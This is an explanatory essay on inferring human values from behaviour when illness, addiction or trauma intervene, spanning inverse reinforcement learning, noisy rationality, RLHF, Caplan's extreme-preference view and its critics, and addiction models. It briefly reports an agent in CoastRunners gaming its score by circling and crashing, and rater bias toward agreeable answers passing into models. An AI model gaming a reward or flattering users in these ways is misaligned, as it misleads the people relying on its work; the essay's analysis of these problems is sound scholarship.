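# Illness and trauma as sources of irrational behaviour, and how models of human values can account for them

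## How values are inferred from behaviour, and where illness enters

Economists, psychologists and the builders of AI systems infer what people value mainly from what they choose. A person who buys the same newspaper every morning probably likes reading it. Pain, depression, addiction and trauma make this inference harder because they can change what a person does with or without changing what the person cares about, and an observer sees only the behaviour. Psychiatrists, economists and philosophers have given conflicting accounts of what such behaviour shows. Their disagreement now matters to engineers too, because some AI systems learn what to do for people by observing their behaviour.

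### From behaviour to values

A machine that acts on someone's behalf needs a way to tell better outcomes from worse ones. Engineers usually supply a reward function, a numerical model of how much a person values each outcome. The numbers are easy to choose in chess, where a win counts for more than a loss. Nobody knows how to write them down for most of life, and a plausible first attempt can fail badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where a program trained to score points never finished the course because it could score highly by crashing round in circles.

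The alternative is to learn the reward function from people's behaviour. This task is called inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program already has a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. The observer starts from a person's policy, which is what the person observably does in each situation (for example, walking to work when it is dry and taking the bus when it rains). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* (Ruiz-Serra and Harré, 2023) gives the original statement of the problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The observer measures a person's behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, then uses these measurements, what the person could perceive and, if available, a model of the surroundings to work out which reward function the person is optimising.

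Economists had a version of this idea decades earlier. Revealed preference is the principle that people's choices show what they prefer, and Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, traces it to Paul Samuelson's work of 1948. Li also lists the standard reasons for doubting it. People may be misinformed, have few options, or have adjusted their wants to what they could get.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of behaviour as choices from a set of options, even when they don't look like choices. Someone who compares two robot routes chooses between those two, someone who demonstrates a route chooses from every route they could have shown, and someone who hits the off switch chooses to stop the robot rather than let it carry on. In the last two cases the observer has to guess what the options were, and they warn that a wrong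 guess can spoil the inference. Illness makes wrong guesses more likely, because it can remove options without anyone else noticing.

### Noisy rationality

Suppose a woman walks home every evening by the longer of two routes. She may enjoy walking by the river, she may not know about the short cut, or she may be avoiding the street where someone once robbed her. Her behaviour, or policy, is the same in all three cases. To infer her values from her route, an observer needs an account of her planner, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all her biases and limits. The observer cannot get that account from behaviour alone because, as Armstrong and Mindermann prove, any reward function can produce any behaviour given a suitable planner. The observer therefore also needs a normative assumption about what counts as a value and what counts as an error.

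The usual one is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. It holds that people choose better options more often, with random errors. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value), so that

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions.

The inverse temperature, β, measures choice consistency, or how reliably a person picks the option they rate higher. For example, a person with a free evening might choose between a concert worth 2 to them and a film at home worth 1. With β = 1, the concert gets a weight of exp(2) ≈ 7.39 and the film exp(1) ≈ 2.72, so the person chooses the concert 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72) ≈ 73% of the time. With β = 3 they choose it about 95% of the time, and with β = 0 they choose it 50% of the time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the same range, from completely random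 choice at β = 0 to flawless choice as β goes to infinity.

An observer can use the formula in reverse to infer values from choices. An observer who sees a person choose the concert over the film on 73% of evenings can work out that β times the gap in value is about 1. The estimated gap then depends on how consistent the observer assumes the person to be: if β is 1, the concert is worth one unit more than the film, and if β is 0.5, it is worth two units more.

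There are decent reasons for using the formula. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a person who settles for options that are good enough on average, with a lower β for someone who settles for less. Its weakness is that it treats errors as random. Whenever β is above zero, it predicts that a person will choose the better of two options more than half the time, so it cannot describe someone who usually chooses the option that is worse by their own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann note that real people make systematic errors, and that when someone repeats the same mistake, the method treats the mistake as a preference. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes the general point that if noisy rationality cannot explain what people do when the reward is already known, it cannot recover the right reward from what they do. This problem is called misspecification, which means using a model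 of the person that is wrong in kind or in its numbers.

People also change as they learn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a viewer who tries several genres before finding out that they like thrillers, while a recommendation system watches from the first film. They prove that for one broad class of learners, those whose average shortfall from the best possible choice shrinks to zero, an observer can eventually learn which action is best, but no method can guarantee recovering how much each action is worth. This limit applies even when people are learning normally, without any illness.

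Developers use the same formula to train language models on human ratings. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers and then ranked alternative answers from the model. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer the contractors would prefer, and reinforcement learning then pushed the language model towards answers that scored well. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes comparing two answers as among the simplest and most common forms of feedback. The usual model of these comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, is the two-option formula above with β set to 1, and it has no term for the state the rater was in. Ouyang and colleagues say the result reflects the stated preferences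 of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method as now one of several stages of training, with AI systems supplying some of the ratings that people used to give. He also warns that raters' biases, such as a liking for answers that agree with them, pass into the finished model.

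### Where illness can act

Computational psychiatry describes mental disorders with mathematical models of learning and choice. Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *A Reinforcement Learning and Decision-Making framework for understanding Mental Disorders*, divide a decision into stages: representing the situation, valuing the options, selecting an action and evaluating the result. A problem at one stage can affect the others. For someone trying to infer a person's values, illness can matter in five ways. It can change which actions are possible or how hard they are, what outcomes are worth to the person, what they expect, how far ahead they plan, and whether they act on the plan.

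The plainest way illness affects behaviour is by making some actions harder or more painful. A man with severe arthritis stops cooking and lives on ready meals. He may like the same food as before, but chopping vegetables now hurts, and an observer who doesn't account for the pain will conclude that he is fond of ready meals.

Illness can also change how rewarding a person finds an outcome. A woman with depression puts on a record she has loved for years, feels nothing, and after a few weeks stops playing it. Clinicians call this loss of pleasure anhedonia. Modellers often describe it as a fall in reward sensitivity (ρ), which is how strongly a given reward counts for a person. The model does not determine whether a lower ρ means that her values have changed, or that she still holds them but something is interfering with how she feels and acts.

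Behaviour also depends on expectations. Ruiz-Serra and Harré treat beliefs separately from rewards because people with the same desire act differently when their beliefs differ. Moutoussis, Story and Dolan (2015), in *The computational psychiatry of reward*, describe someone who does not know that palpitations and breathlessness have common harmless causes. This person may mistake them for signs of serious illness, which makes panic more likely. Their wish to stay alive is ordinary, but their expectation is wrong. People form expectations from experience, and the learning rate is how far one new outcome shifts an expectation. Experience can mislead even a sound learner, so *Decision-Theoretic Psychiatry* separates failures in how a person frames a problem or thinks it through from failures that stem from what they have experienced in their environment.

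How far ahead a person plans matters most when relief is immediate and the harm comes later. A drinker keeps a bottle near because it will end tonight's misery, and gives little weight to how they will feel when the alcohol wears off. Moutoussis and colleagues classify this example as attaching too much value to relief, although they explain it mainly by the drinker's discounting of what comes afterwards. The places on the list are harder to separate in a real person than in theory.

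People may also have a plan and fail to act on it. A smoker who sincerely intends to quit may still light a cigarette with the first coffee of the day. In goal-directed choice, a person chooses an action based on its expected outcome and the current value of that outcome. Lee and colleagues contrast this with habit, which past rewards have reinforced, and with Pavlovian responses, which are built-in tendencies to approach signs of reward and avoid signs of harm. One way to distinguish goal-directed choice from habit is to make the outcome worthless. A goal-directed chooser then stops, while someone acting from habit tends to carry on.

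Someone who doesn't care about an outcome can behave the same way as someone who can't work out how to get it. Moutoussis and colleagues imagine a person with two buttons, one that delivers jellied eel four times in ten and another that delivers it six times in ten. The person presses both equally. They may have worked out the odds perfectly and not care for eel, or they may love eel and be unable to work out the odds. Moutoussis and colleagues think that telling these explanations apart ideally requires asking about the person's experience as well as testing their behaviour.

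### Illness is not the same as error

Most choices that ill people make are not irrational. Someone with depression still compares prices and takes an umbrella when it looks like rain. Even when illness changes a choice, the change may be sensible. The man with arthritis is responding correctly to the added pain, and a healthy cook whose hands hurt as much might well do the same.

A diagnosis also doesn't show by itself that a particular decision went wrong. Lee and colleagues count 227 symptom combinations that qualify as major depression, and people who share a symptom can differ in the process behind it. An observer therefore cannot tell from the diagnosis which of the five places, if any, was involved in a given decision. Moutoussis and colleagues add that where eccentric reasoning becomes a disorder often remains a matter of cultural judgement. *Correcting the Brain?* argues that psychiatry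 should presume agency even when someone's reasoning seems to be in doubt. For the hard cases, law and medicine have a narrower standard, decision-making capacity, which concerns whether a person can make a particular decision, so someone may lack it for one decision and have it for another.

Now take a person who, since falling ill, accepts 40% of invitations from friends. An observer who assumes noisy rationality and knows nothing of the illness has to conclude that this person values staying in more than going out, because on that assumption the better option wins more often. That conclusion is one of five rival readings:

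- The person prefers to stay in, and the preference is as much theirs as anyone else's, however unusual it looks.
- The person wants to go and thinks it would be worth going, but the illness has broken the link between what they value and what they do.
- Illness has changed the wanting itself, so that an evening with friends now appeals less than it used to.
- Friends matter to the person as much as ever, and bad experiences have taught them to expect that the evening will go badly.
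- The acceptances and refusals cannot settle what the person values; only their considered judgement can, meaning what they endorse on reflection, informed and in a state they accept as fit for deciding.

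## The view that disordered behaviour shows unusual preferences

The simplest interpretation of someone who turns down most invitations is that they prefer to stay in, whether or not the habit began with an illness. The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz defended a general version of this idea for more than forty years. He thought people's wants vary far more than most of us assume. Some people join monasteries, some climb mountains and some hardly leave the house. He believed psychiatrists call people ill when they cannot imagine wanting what those people want. In *The Economics of Szasz*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2006) restated the argument using consumer theory and gave a test for it.

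### Diagnosis as a moral judgement

When Szasz called mental illness a myth, he meant that a psychiatric diagnosis is not a medical finding. He accepted that people behave strangely and have trouble coping, and he did not deny that behaviour depends on the brain. But he thought that a psychiatrist who diagnoses a personality disorder judges what someone ought to want, whereas a doctor who diagnoses cancer describes what has gone wrong in a body. He compared mental illness to being dissatisfied with a television because we dislike the programme, rather than because the set is broken. Szasz would accept an illness of the brain if someone could show him the damage. Pathologists could do that for paresis, a form of syphilis that attacks the brain, but not for schizophrenia.

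Evidence about genes and brain chemistry doesn't directly refute Caplan's view. He points out that nobody would conclude that being a nun is an illness if nuns had distinctive brain chemistry, and that twin studies find genetic influence on almost every form of behaviour. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander disagrees with nearly everything else in Caplan's argument, but concedes in *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* that neurobiology alone cannot refute it.

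The main warning comes from 1973, when the American Psychiatric Association voted to take homosexuality off its list of mental illnesses. According to Caplan, who relies on Ronald Bayer's history of the episode, no new experiment had overturned the old classification, but psychiatrists' moral judgement had changed, or at least their willingness to state it in the face of gay activism. Robert Spitzer, who led the association's committee on classification, said he had given little thought to removing voyeurism and fetishism, perhaps because voyeurs and fetishists had not yet organised to demand it.

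This account is a bit one-sided. In the 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker found that expert judges could not tell gay men from straight men by their results on psychological tests. Spitzer defended the change by arguing that a disorder has to cause distress or impair a person's functioning. But choosing distress and impairment as the criteria is itself a value judgement, so the warning still applies. An observer who treated the 1972 diagnostic manual as a list of errors to correct would have discarded the real wishes of a great many people.

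### Preferences, constraints and the incentive test

Consumer theory explains people's choices by their preferences and by what their money, time and strength allow them to do. Caplan argues that physical illness mostly reduces what a person can do. Someone with flu, for example, walks fewer miles for each hour of rest they give up. He argues that most mental illness is an extreme preference and doesn't change the person's options. He defines an extreme preference as one that few people share or condone and that has large consequences for the person's life, but that still obeys the axioms of choice theory (someone who prefers gin to work and work to sleep also prefers gin to sleep).

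On this view, an alcoholic likes drinking so much that he willingly risks his family and career for it, and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) is a strong dislike of work combined with a strong taste for variety. Caplan interprets the diagnostic manual's "difficulty" sustaining attention as dislike, and he remarks that nobody accuses a boy with ADHD of forgetting to play video games. He counts Alzheimer's disease and genuine hallucinations as constraints rather than preferences. In *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness*, he says he is open to the possibility that no mental illness exists but not convinced of it.

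For doubtful cases, Caplan proposes the "gun-to-the-head test", which asks whether a change of incentives alone would change the behaviour. Nobody could slow their heart to ten beats a minute, even to save their life. By this test, an alcoholic who would put down the glass at gunpoint could have put it down all along and preferred not to. A writer on Econlib, an economics website, contrasts a diabetic, who cannot normalise his insulin under threat, with a compulsive overeater, who can put down the doughnut. The test is more conclusive when the threat works. When it fails, Caplan infers only that the person very probably couldn't comply, because a few people would rather die than give way.

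Milder versions of the test occur in real life. Caplan cites research finding that people buy less of a hard drug when its price rises. He also cites token economies, in which psychiatric wards give patients tokens for washing, joining group activities and following the rules. Patients exchange the tokens for snacks, magazines or passes to walk in the grounds. The tokens improve hygiene, deter violence and can even reduce delusional talk.

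That last result matters to him because delusions look like the hardest case for his view, since a fixed false belief sounds more like a broken faculty than a taste. He answers that people can have preferences about what to believe. Many religious and political believers relax their usual standards of evidence because a belief gives them identity and meaning, and psychiatrists exempt religious beliefs from the definition of a delusion. Szasz imagined a man called Jones whom nobody cares about, and who decides that the FBI is tapping his phone because only an important man would be worth the trouble. Caplan's main example is John Nash, the Nobel prize-winning mathematician with paranoid schizophrenia. Nash behaved more normally when he wanted to get out of hospital, and he later compared rejecting his delusions to dieting. Caplan argues that a man who really couldn't help seeing himself as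 a godlike figure would have expected to free himself whenever he liked, so he would have had no reason to fool his doctors.

The evidence about delusions is the weakest part of the case. A man who believes he has a secret mission may also know that his doctors think he's mad, so he has a good reason to keep quiet. Alexander says that if someone threatened him with old-fashioned shock treatment, he would say Greenland was as far south as they wanted while still believing it is in the north. The token programmes have the same problem, because patients may talk less about their delusions without having fewer of them. Alexander also describes a symptom that incentives did not change. Some people with schizophrenia have formal thought disorder, in which an answer about medication might drift to a dream, then to Labradors, then to Canada. He told such patients that he was more likely to discharge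 them if they could form a coherent sentence, and they generally couldn't. These were informal experiments, but by the incentive test they point to a lost ability.

### Rational addiction

Alcohol and drugs are firmer ground for the view, partly because economists already had a model of them. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy describe a person whose enjoyment depends on how much they consume now, c, and on a stock, S, left over from what they consumed before. The stock fades at a rate δ and grows with use:

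S next month = (1 − δ) × S this month + c this month.

If half the stock fades each month, someone who drinks four bottles a month ends up with a stock of eight. After they stop, the stock falls to four, then two, then one. In a harmful addiction, a larger stock makes the person worse off overall, through poor health or through tolerance, where the same amount gives less pleasure than before. It also raises the benefit of one more drink, so past drinking makes present drinking more attractive. The person foresees all this and chooses the course with the highest total enjoyment over their life, giving less weight to later enjoyment.

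Much of what addicts do follows from these assumptions. Use grows into addiction when the stock increases the desire to use by more than the expected future harm reduces it, which happens more easily in people who care little about the future. A divorce or a lost job can tip someone from light use into heavy use. If a strong addiction ends, it ends abruptly. Becker and Murphy thought that addicts could be unhappy but would be even unhappier if someone took the drug away. The model also predicts that people will cut down now if they expect a price rise later. In 1994 Becker and Murphy, with Michael Grossman, tested the model on American cigarette sales. They estimated that a permanent 10% price rise reduces smoking by 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run.

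Later work makes that fit less impressive. Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst (2004) applied the same kind of test to ordinary groceries and found that milk also appeared to be rationally addictive. Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi (2001) showed that smokers who look ahead but give today more weight than they would like respond to an expected price rise much as Becker and Murphy's planners do. The models differ on what is good for the smoker. The best cigarette tax is at least a dollar a pack higher in Gruber and Kőszegi's model, because the tax helps smokers do what they already wanted to do. Someone inferring values cannot tell from sales figures that fit both models whether smokers are carrying out a plan or failing to keep one.

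### Trials that pay people to abstain

Clinics have come close to running the incentive test in trials that pay patients for clean drug tests. Stephen Higgins and colleagues (1994) gave 40 people dependent on cocaine 24 weeks of behavioural treatment. For the first 12 weeks, they also offered half of them vouchers, which could be spent on goods, for cocaine-free urine samples. Staff took three samples a week. The first clean sample earned $2.50 and each further one earned $1.25 more than the last, with a $10 bonus for every three in a row. A positive sample reset the payment to $2.50. A patient whose samples were all clean could earn $997.50. In the voucher group, 75% completed treatment, compared with 40% of the others, and the average period of continuous abstinence from cocaine was 11.7 weeks, compared with 6.0.

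Kenneth Silverman and colleagues (1999) offered larger sums to methadone patients who had kept using cocaine during an earlier voucher scheme. Each patient went through three nine-week periods, in which they could earn nothing, $382 or $3,480 for perfect abstinence. In the $3,480 period, 45% stayed off cocaine for at least four weeks. Only one patient stayed off it for more than two weeks in the $382 period, and none did in the unpaid period. Kevin Volpp and colleagues (2009) followed smokers for longer. They randomised 878 employees of a large American company and offered one group up to $750 for taking a course, quitting and staying off cigarettes. About a year after the start, 14.7% of that group had quit, compared with 5.0% of the rest. Six months later, after the payments had ended, the figures were 9.4% and 3.6%.

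These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that addicts literally cannot stop. People who had failed many times stopped for modest sums, and in Silverman's trial more of them stopped when the sum was larger, as an economist would expect. But more than half of his patients did not abstain for four weeks with $3,480 at stake, and someone who can abstain for nine weeks with frequent tests may not be able to do it alone for years. The trials also don't show which choice the person approves of. Everyone in Higgins's trial had come to a clinic for treatment. The vouchers may have shown that they preferred what the vouchers could buy to cocaine, or may have given them another reason to stop when they already wanted to.

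Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, illustrates this with invented numbers. He imagines a man whose wish to work and look after his family has a strength of 100 and whose urge to drink has a strength of 200, and supposes that the stronger always wins. Naltrexone, a drug that weakens the urge, lowers it to 180. New friends at Alcoholics Anonymous raise the pull of sobriety from 100 to 120, and therapy and a threat from his boss raise it to 150. He then puts down $20,000 that he will lose if he drinks, and reads a book on self-control. These bring the pull of sobriety to 190, and he stops drinking. A few months later a friend dies and he drops out of his meetings. The pull of sobriety falls to 170, the urge returns to 200, and he drinks again. What he wants for himself stays the same throughout, although his behaviour changes twice. Alexander uses "goals" for the preferences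 people endorse and "urges" for those they would rather not have.

In *The Depression Preference*, Caplan says that alcoholics value heavy drinking above family harmony, though they don't necessarily like that about themselves. He bets that many would press a button to get rid of the craving. He calls this wish a meta-preference and denies that it turns the underlying preference into a disease. He may be right about the word "disease", but an observer deciding whether to bring an alcoholic a drink still needs to know whether to act on the preference or the meta-preference, and the incentive test does not settle that.

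### Alexander's objections and Caplan's replies

In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander sets out four objections and complains that Caplan has never answered them. Caplan's longest reply, from 2020, was written before this list but addresses some of the same points.

The most damaging objection is that physical illnesses fail the test too. At gunpoint, a person with a migraine would leave their dark room and go to a loud party. By the test's logic they were able to go all along, so a migraine is a preference for lying in the dark. Someone with an itchy rash would also stop scratching at gunpoint, so by the same logic the rash is a preference for scratching. Caplan's nearest answer is that real illness lowers both desire and ability: when he is ill he doesn't feel like lifting weights, and the most he can bench-press also falls. Alexander replies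 that people with flu mind feeling too ill to work and don't care how much they can lift. The objection succeeds, because the person with the migraine wants their head not to hurt, as everyone does, and has to avoid light to achieve that. Calling the migraine a preference for the dark repeats the mistake of the observer who thought a man with arthritis was fond of ready meals.

Alexander also argues that inability comes in degrees. He can run five kilometres before he tires. If a demon threatened to kill him, he might manage six, then seven. If his family's lives were also at stake, he might run another hundred metres before collapsing. It seems odd to say that he merely preferred not to run 7.1 km but was unable to run 7.2. Caplan replies that he always acknowledged grey areas, that they are small, and that the two categories cover every case, because anyone who does something either wanted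 to or had to. He is right that a distinction can be real even if its boundary is blurred, but the running example shows that his two categories leave out how hard or painful an action is. A model can represent this as a penalty that grows until no incentive could outweigh it. Much of his economic account still holds with this change, but a refusal no longer shows that the person didn't care about the outcome.

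The sharp division between physical and mental illness is harder to defend. Cancer leaves people too sick to want food or to get up, though many could do both at gunpoint, while depression can damage memory, anxiety can keep people awake, and nobody can choose to have a normal heartbeat during a panic attack. Caplan had already allowed that physical illness can change preferences, and he claims only that a large fraction of mental illness consists of unusual preferences. The objection makes that fraction smaller but doesn't refute him. An observer would also have to judge each symptom separately, since a single diagnosis can cover both unusual preferences and limits on what a person can do.

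Alexander's last objection is that no result could refute the theory. Some people with depression kill themselves, and some people in a psychotic state keep attacking armed police who have warned that they will shoot. If even the threat of death doesn't change the behaviour, the test implies that the person couldn't help it, but a defender can always say that they preferred to die. Alexander admits that he can't disprove this and can only call it far-fetched. His objection is only partly right, because Caplan does accept that when a threat fails, the person was probably unable to change, so the test can count against him. But Caplan also allows that some people would choose death over changing. He can use this to explain away any particular case, and he gives no rule for when it applies.

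Caplan and Alexander also disagree about how far to believe what people say about themselves. Caplan notes that regret is a good way to escape blame, and in a 2018 post on Econlib he compares "I can't stop drinking" to "I can't come to your party", a polite way of saying that one would rather not. He also argues statistically that if ten people in 10,000 report a strange condition and one person in a thousand lies, the condition may not exist. This argument works for rare conditions, but too many people report struggling to control their drinking for one liar in a thousand to account for them. Alexander describes a man who attends Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years, binges once and then attempts suicide out of shame, which is far more than someone would do just to disguise a taste for drink.

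Caplan's strongest reply uses the 1973 declassification of homosexuality as a mental disorder against Alexander. He bets that most gay teenagers would take a pill to remove their attraction to their own sex, and asks whether that makes them sick. Alexander accepts that his own account has awkward consequences here, and adds the case of someone of normal weight who wishes they had no appetite. He says no definition of disease will sort every case, and would let each person decide which of their wants to treat. Caplan has a point, because people can disown a want when they are ashamed of it or others would punish them for it, so wishing an urge away doesn't prove that it is a malfunction.

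### What a value learner built on this view would do

A system that inferred values in this way would first work out which actions were open to the person, and then fit a reward function to their choices among those actions, using the same assumptions it uses for everyone else. If the person who accepts four invitations out of ten could have gone every time, noisy rationality with β = 1 implies that an evening in is worth ln(6 ÷ 4) ≈ 0.41 more to them than an evening out. If they were in hospital for four of the six evenings they refused, the system would drop those evenings, because going out wasn't an option. That would leave four acceptances out of six, and the system would infer that going out is worth ln(4 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.69 more to them than staying in. But if dread kept them at home on those four evenings, the system would keep all ten, because a large enough threat would have made them go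 out, and it would conclude that they prefer to stay in.

The method is attractive because it applies the same rules to people with a diagnosis as to everyone else, and nobody has to decide which desires come from illness. In 1972 it would have taken a gay couple's life together as evidence of what they wanted. But it also takes choices made under pressure at face value, so it would have done less well with a gay man who married a woman out of fear.

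A system that adopts this view goes wrong on pain and craving. In one of Alexander's examples, a woman has looked forward to her child's wedding for years, but gets a terrible migraine just before leaving and stays in her room. She could have gone if someone had threatened to shoot her, so the system records no lost ability and infers that she would rather lie in her room than see her child married. To avoid this error, the system would have to treat the pain as a burden the migraine imposed, separate from how much she valued the wedding, but her behaviour that day shows only the difference between the two.

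## The view that mental disorder breaks the link between values and action

Caplan infers what a person most wants from what they do. Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, thinks this inference fails in much of mental illness. *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences* (Sripada, 2022) argues that people have spontaneous urges and only a limited ability to regulate them, so they can regularly do things they don't want to do. On this view, the person who accepts four invitations out of ten may want to go to all of them.

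### Urges and the limits of regulation

Economists and many philosophers assume that people have desires of different strengths and always act on the strongest. If so, every intentional act reveals what the person most wanted at the time. On this view, a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) who washes his hands for the thirteenth time in a row, though his skin has already split, must have wanted to wash them more than anything else. Even Alexander's example of the drinker, which he meant as a reply to Caplan, depends on the assumption that people always act on their strongest desire.

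Sripada distinguishes two kinds of motivation. Goals are fairly stable and fit what a person judges best on reflection. "Pulses" arise by themselves, and include cravings, habits, intrusive memories and the pull of a phone that has just buzzed. A person acts on a pulse unless they block it. Psychologists study this blocking with the Stroop task, in which volunteers name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. Reading the word is automatic, so naming the colour takes effort. People can also regulate cravings. When researchers ask smokers to reduce their response to pictures of cigarettes, brain scans typically show more activity in regions involved in control and less in regions involved in reward.

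According to Sripada, people act against what they most want when three conditions hold together:

- Their strongest overall desire is to do one thing, such as follow a lecture.
- A pulse inclines them to do something else, such as listen to a ticking clock.
- Their ability to regulate the pulse is too weak or unreliable to stop it.

Everyone meets these conditions sometimes. Sripada thinks people with mental disorders meet them constantly, because they have large numbers of abnormal pulses for months or years, and some also regulate pulses less well.

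A woman with OCD might think a hundred times a day that her hands are contaminated, and feel an urge to wash each time. She can resist any one urge, but resisting is unpleasant and uses the same limited mental capacity that she needs to plan a meal or solve a problem at work. If she resisted every urge, she would spend much of the day under strain and have little attention left for anything else. Sripada argues that this accumulated burden exceeds her control.

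This is also his answer to the gun-to-the-head test. The threat shows that she can resist for a few minutes with her life at stake, but not that she could resist every urge from March to December while holding down a job. Her inability only becomes visible over weeks, whereas a paralysed man's is obvious as soon as he tries to stand.

In ADHD, by contrast, resisting a distraction takes little effort and usually succeeds, but there are a great many distractions. Someone who resists 99 in every 100 and meets 50 in an hour has about a 61% chance of getting through the hour without a lapse (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). If they resist only 95 in every 100, the chance falls to about 8%. Sripada thinks that people with depression often don't try to regulate their gloomy thoughts because the thoughts seem true. Nobody can monitor their own thinking all day, and few people have learned the techniques that therapists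 teach for challenging such thoughts.

Sripada's best evidence is that many people with these disorders seek treatment. A woman with ADHD who really preferred distraction to order would have little reason to attend a clinic month after month. She might be going because other people disapprove of her lateness, but if their disapproval mattered more to her than the distractions, she could simply stop being late. Sripada also thinks Caplan's idea of a meta-preference leads to a dilemma. If her wish to lose the preference is stronger than the preference, distraction isn't what she most wants, and if it is weaker, her visits to the clinic make no sense.

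A person's stronger desire can change from hour to hour, which the dilemma leaves out. A drinker may prefer to drink on Saturday night and to go to the clinic on Monday morning, like the smokers in Gruber and Kőszegi's model, who give the present more weight than they would like. Seeking treatment therefore shows that a person is in conflict, but not that their regulation has failed.

Treatment for OCD also suggests that the burden can shrink. In exposure and ritual prevention, patients deliberately touch things they fear and then don't wash. Edna Foa and colleagues (2005) compared this therapy with a drug and a placebo in 122 adults. After 12 weeks, 62% of patients who started the therapy had responded, compared with 8% on placebo. Many people with OCD can therefore resist their urges for weeks with a therapist's help, and the urges usually weaken as they do.

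### Whether giving in to a burden is a choice

An economist could accept Sripada's description of OCD and still say that the woman chooses to wash. Suppose each wash does her 5 units of harm, through sore skin and lost time. Resisting the first urge of the day does her 1 unit of harm, and resisting each later urge does 0.05 more than the one before. Resisting the 80th urge does 4.95 units of harm and resisting the 82nd does 5.05, so she, like anyone facing the same harms, does best to resist about 80 urges and then start washing.

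This objection is right about OCD as Sripada describes it, but Caplan's conclusion still doesn't follow. Her washing shows how hard it has become to resist the urges, and it isn't evidence that she likes washing or cares unusually much about clean hands. If the urges stopped, she would presumably wash about as often as other people. An observer can therefore treat her as a competent planner as long as they account for how hard it is to resist, just as they have to account for pain when interpreting the behaviour of the man with arthritis.

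The objection doesn't work for ADHD. A student whose attention drifts to the clock hasn't compared the clock with the lecture and decided that listening takes too much effort. A model of her behaviour needs an error rate, with errors biased towards whatever is most distracting. Noisy rationality can't represent this bias, because it makes her more likely to choose the option she values more.

The payment trials test lasting control better than a threat at gunpoint does, because they kept the incentive in place for weeks. Some of Silverman's patients stayed off cocaine for the largest payment and others did not. Sripada's account fits both groups, since the burden may have been lighter for some patients than for others. But it can fit almost any other result too, unless someone measures the burden separately from the behaviour it is meant to explain. In laboratory studies of particular disorders,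 researchers try to identify more exactly what goes wrong.

### Wanting and liking in addiction

In 1993 the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that the brain produces the pull towards a reward separately from the pleasure of having it. They called these "wanting" and "liking". Wanting in this sense depends on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, and cues such as the sight of a syringe can trigger it. Robinson and Berridge argued that repeated drug use makes some people's wanting system overreact to drug cues for years, even though these people like the drug no more than before and sometimes less.

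Cindy Wyvell and Berridge separated wanting from liking in rats in 2000. The rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets, and separately learned that a 30-second light meant free sugar. The researchers then injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into a brain region called the nucleus accumbens, and stopped delivering sugar. When the light came on, the rats pressed the lever much more after amphetamine than after an inactive injection. Yet the same doses did not increase the mouth movements that rats make when they taste something they like.

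Later animal studies have found the same separation in several forms. The evidence in people is thinner, but some of it is striking. Richard Lamb and colleagues (1991) found that former heroin users would work for a dose of morphine so small that they rated its effects no differently from a placebo's. Some people with Parkinson's disease begin to gamble compulsively when they take drugs that act on dopamine. But Eva Pool and colleagues (2016) reviewed human studies of wanting and found that many had instead asked people how pleasant they expected a reward to be, which is closer to predicted liking. Robinson and Berridge defended the theory in a 2025 review, thirty years after they first proposed it.

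In this theory, the part of the planner that changes is the weight a cue gives to an action at the moment of choice. The person's reward function can stay the same if it represents what they like or what they endorse on reflection. Someone who treats the strength of wanting as a measure of value would say that the amphetamine changed what the rats valued. The experiment can't show which description is right because they differ only in their normative assumption.

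### Faulty learning and cue-triggered mistakes

The neuroscientist David Redish described a different fault in 2004. His model concerns how people learn what an action is worth, and it uses a quantity called the prediction error, which is the gap between what someone gets and what they expected. Liebenow, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders*, give the standard formula:

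prediction error = reward now + γ × expected value of the next situation − expected value of the present situation.

Here γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The learner multiplies the error by the learning rate and adds the result to the old expectation. When a café's coffee is exactly as good as expected, the error is zero and the expectation doesn't change. In animals, many dopamine neurons fire in proportion to this error.

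Addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so Redish supposed that each dose produces a positive error, D, that learning can never cancel. Suppose a dose is worth 10, the learning rate is 0.1 and D is 2. Ordinary learning would stop once the person expected 10. In Redish's model, each further dose adds 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the expected value, so 50 more doses raise it to 20, twice what the drug delivers. The person still picks the option with the highest expected value, as a good planner should, but one of the planner's learned values is wrong. An observer who didn't know this would conclude that the drug was worth 20 to the person.

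Researchers can test Redish's model in animals. If a light already predicts food, a rat learns little about a tone added alongside it, because the food is no longer a surprise. Psychologists call this effect blocking. If cocaine always produced a positive error, as Redish proposed, it would always be a surprise, and the rat should learn about the tone. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues (2007) ran this experiment with cocaine and found ordinary blocking, which counts against the claim that the error never disappears, at least for cocaine.

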